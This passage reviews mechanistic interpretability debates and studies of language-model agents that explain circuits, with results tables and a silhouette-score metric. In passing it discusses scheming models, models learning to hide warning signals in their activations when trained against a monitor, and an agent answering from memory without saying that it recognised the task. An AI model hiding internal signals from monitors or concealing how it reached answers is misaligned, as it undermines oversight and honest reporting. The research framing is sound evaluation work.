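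In the comments on the December post, Richard objected to choosing projects by their expected impact within ten years. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking for such predictions steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Rohin replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which could also substantially reduce the risks from AI. Richard answered that relying on work without a principled basis means relying on luck.

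Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) made a similar case using the history of glassmaking. Venetian craftsmen were already making spectacles, a great practical success, when Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter through a telescope. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time, so his curiosity had a purpose. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Google DeepMind's team also sees a place for curiosity, but aims to explore for only about two weeks before looking for a proxy task that confirms the result.

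Others criticised the choice of tasks. One commenter doubted that problems in current models are good substitutes for problems in future ones. For example, forcing a model to begin its answer with "My secret plan is" may reveal something today, but a more capable model could recognise the trick. The commenter preferred to train models to have such abilities now and test methods on those models. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, criticises *A Pragmatic Vision* for a different reason. It argues that studying a model's internals takes more effort than testing it from outside, so judging both on the same tasks favours work that beats the easier methods over work that adds to understanding.

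*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the original goal. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. A programmer who prints a few values from faulty code learns a little from each run, whereas one who uses a debugger can find many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of a model to have the same advantage when its behaviour fits several explanations, only one of which is that it is scheming. Developers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

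Gao argues that progress towards this goal is measurable too. The name circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In models that Gao's team trained to be sparse, about half a dozen channels and neurons explained behaviours of similar complexity. The team also used a stricter test, replacing the activations of everything else with averages from the whole training text instead of the task's own prompts. But by the strongest measures Gao can think of, every existing method scores zero. The small circuits come from specially trained models, and Gao can only guess that the approach will extend to ordinary ones.

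A commenter replied that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. An analyst who wanted to answer even one question with certainty would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Self-repair and negative heads make this difficult even for an approximate answer, and an analyst who accepts less certainty is working much as the pragmatists do. A supporter of Gao's position argued that partial methods are also limited, because training a model against a warning signal in its activations tends to make the model hide the signal.

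The Sonnet 4.5 audit is good evidence for trying simple methods first when researchers know which concept they want to change, but it is weak evidence about the case Gao cares about most, where researchers have to rule out a mechanism nobody has thought of.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, proposes training an AI system to interpret models. One part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. Another part uses only this list to predict the model's behaviour or answer a person's questions about it. More data and computing power should improve the system, but the complete understanding would stay in the system, and people would get only its answers.

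### An agent that runs the experiments

A less radical option is to give a language model the tools that human analysts use. Haklay and colleagues did this in March 2026 with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives 20 prompts for a task and the list of components in its circuit, and has to explain what each component does. It starts with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten of the prompts, then repeats a cycle:

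1. Analyse the latest results.
2. Write down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Request new experiments and give a reason for each. The available tools are the logit lens, activation patching, attention patterns and a function that numbers the tokens in a prompt.

A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results. The cycle ends when the agent gives a final hypothesis. On average, this took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by function.

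The agent can also write its own prompts. To test whether a head in the name circuit responds only to people, the agent tried the prompt "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to".

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits, ranging from an eight-head circuit for acronyms to a 64-head circuit that tracks which object is in which box. A second language model, GPT-5, read each explanation and chose the published description that fitted it best. The explanation counted as correct if that description belonged to the right group of components. By this measure, both the agent and a simpler system did fairly well but did not consistently match the human analyses. In the simpler system, Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one step, without running further experiments.

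### Why matching published circuits misleads

A high score on this test can be due to chance when there are few options. The published greater-than circuit, for example, has only two groups, so random matching would be right about half the time. A low score can also result from a problem in the published description, such as the doubtful "previous-token" label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M.

The agent may also be able to give the answer without doing the analysis. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the four induction heads and both previous-token heads, with their roles. It also listed the three duplicate-token heads, plus two that Wang and colleagues had not included. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit too.

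This was easy to miss during the test. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. Its answers were not perfect either, even though it could recite the published ones.

To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy hardly changed at low levels of noise but fell substantially when noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the performance. At lower noise levels, Claude could have kept its scores stable either by filling gaps from memory or by detecting the real pattern through the noise.

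Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They exchange the query-key weights and the output-value weights separately, and measure how far each exchange moves the next-token probabilities. The average of the two results is the distance between the heads. A good grouping should put heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. For each head, the silhouette score is

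$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to heads in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to heads in the nearest other group. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$, the score is 0.2.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the human grouping scored 0.21 on average, the agent's groupings 0.03 and random groupings −0.28. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the human one (a rank correlation of 0.74), but the correlation was only 0.03 for the name task in Pythia-160M. The score depends only on how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group the right heads together and describe their function wrongly without lowering its score.

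### Circuits that the agent has not seen

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) kept agents from answering from memory by using 84 small transformers that researchers had trained to follow known programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. They left out two versions of the name task because an agent might remember the answer.

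Their agent, HyVE, studies one component at a time. It observes the component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test contradicts the proposal, the agent tries again, taking the rejected proposal into account. Finally, it gives each component one of five role tags, describes what the component does and infers the task of the whole circuit. The table shows the results with four language models running the agent.

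| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents look better on role tags than on descriptions, but 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, so an agent that always gave that tag would be right 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also being tested, judged the descriptions and the inferred tasks. To limit any bias the models had towards their own answers, Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores, which agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

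The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on their observations. They more often went wrong later, when they designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or ended without a hypothesis that survived testing. This is a serious weakness in an automated analyst because an untested explanation can sound as convincing as a tested one.

The circuits are also very small, averaging two components each. As a harder test, Khan and colleagues gave the agent a published circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The agent explained eight components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six correctly and three partly with GPT-5.4. They acknowledge that memory could again have helped, because the circuit comes from an ordinary model and earlier researchers had described it.

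In both studies, people still chose the task and supplied the circuit. Circuit discovery has largely been limited to a few standard tasks because matched pairs of prompts are hard to write, according to *CircuitKIT*, whose software can also use circuits to compress, edit or fine-tune a model. Haklay and colleagues' agent already designs prompt pairs for its own patching experiments, so writing them for circuit discovery may be a natural step to automate next.
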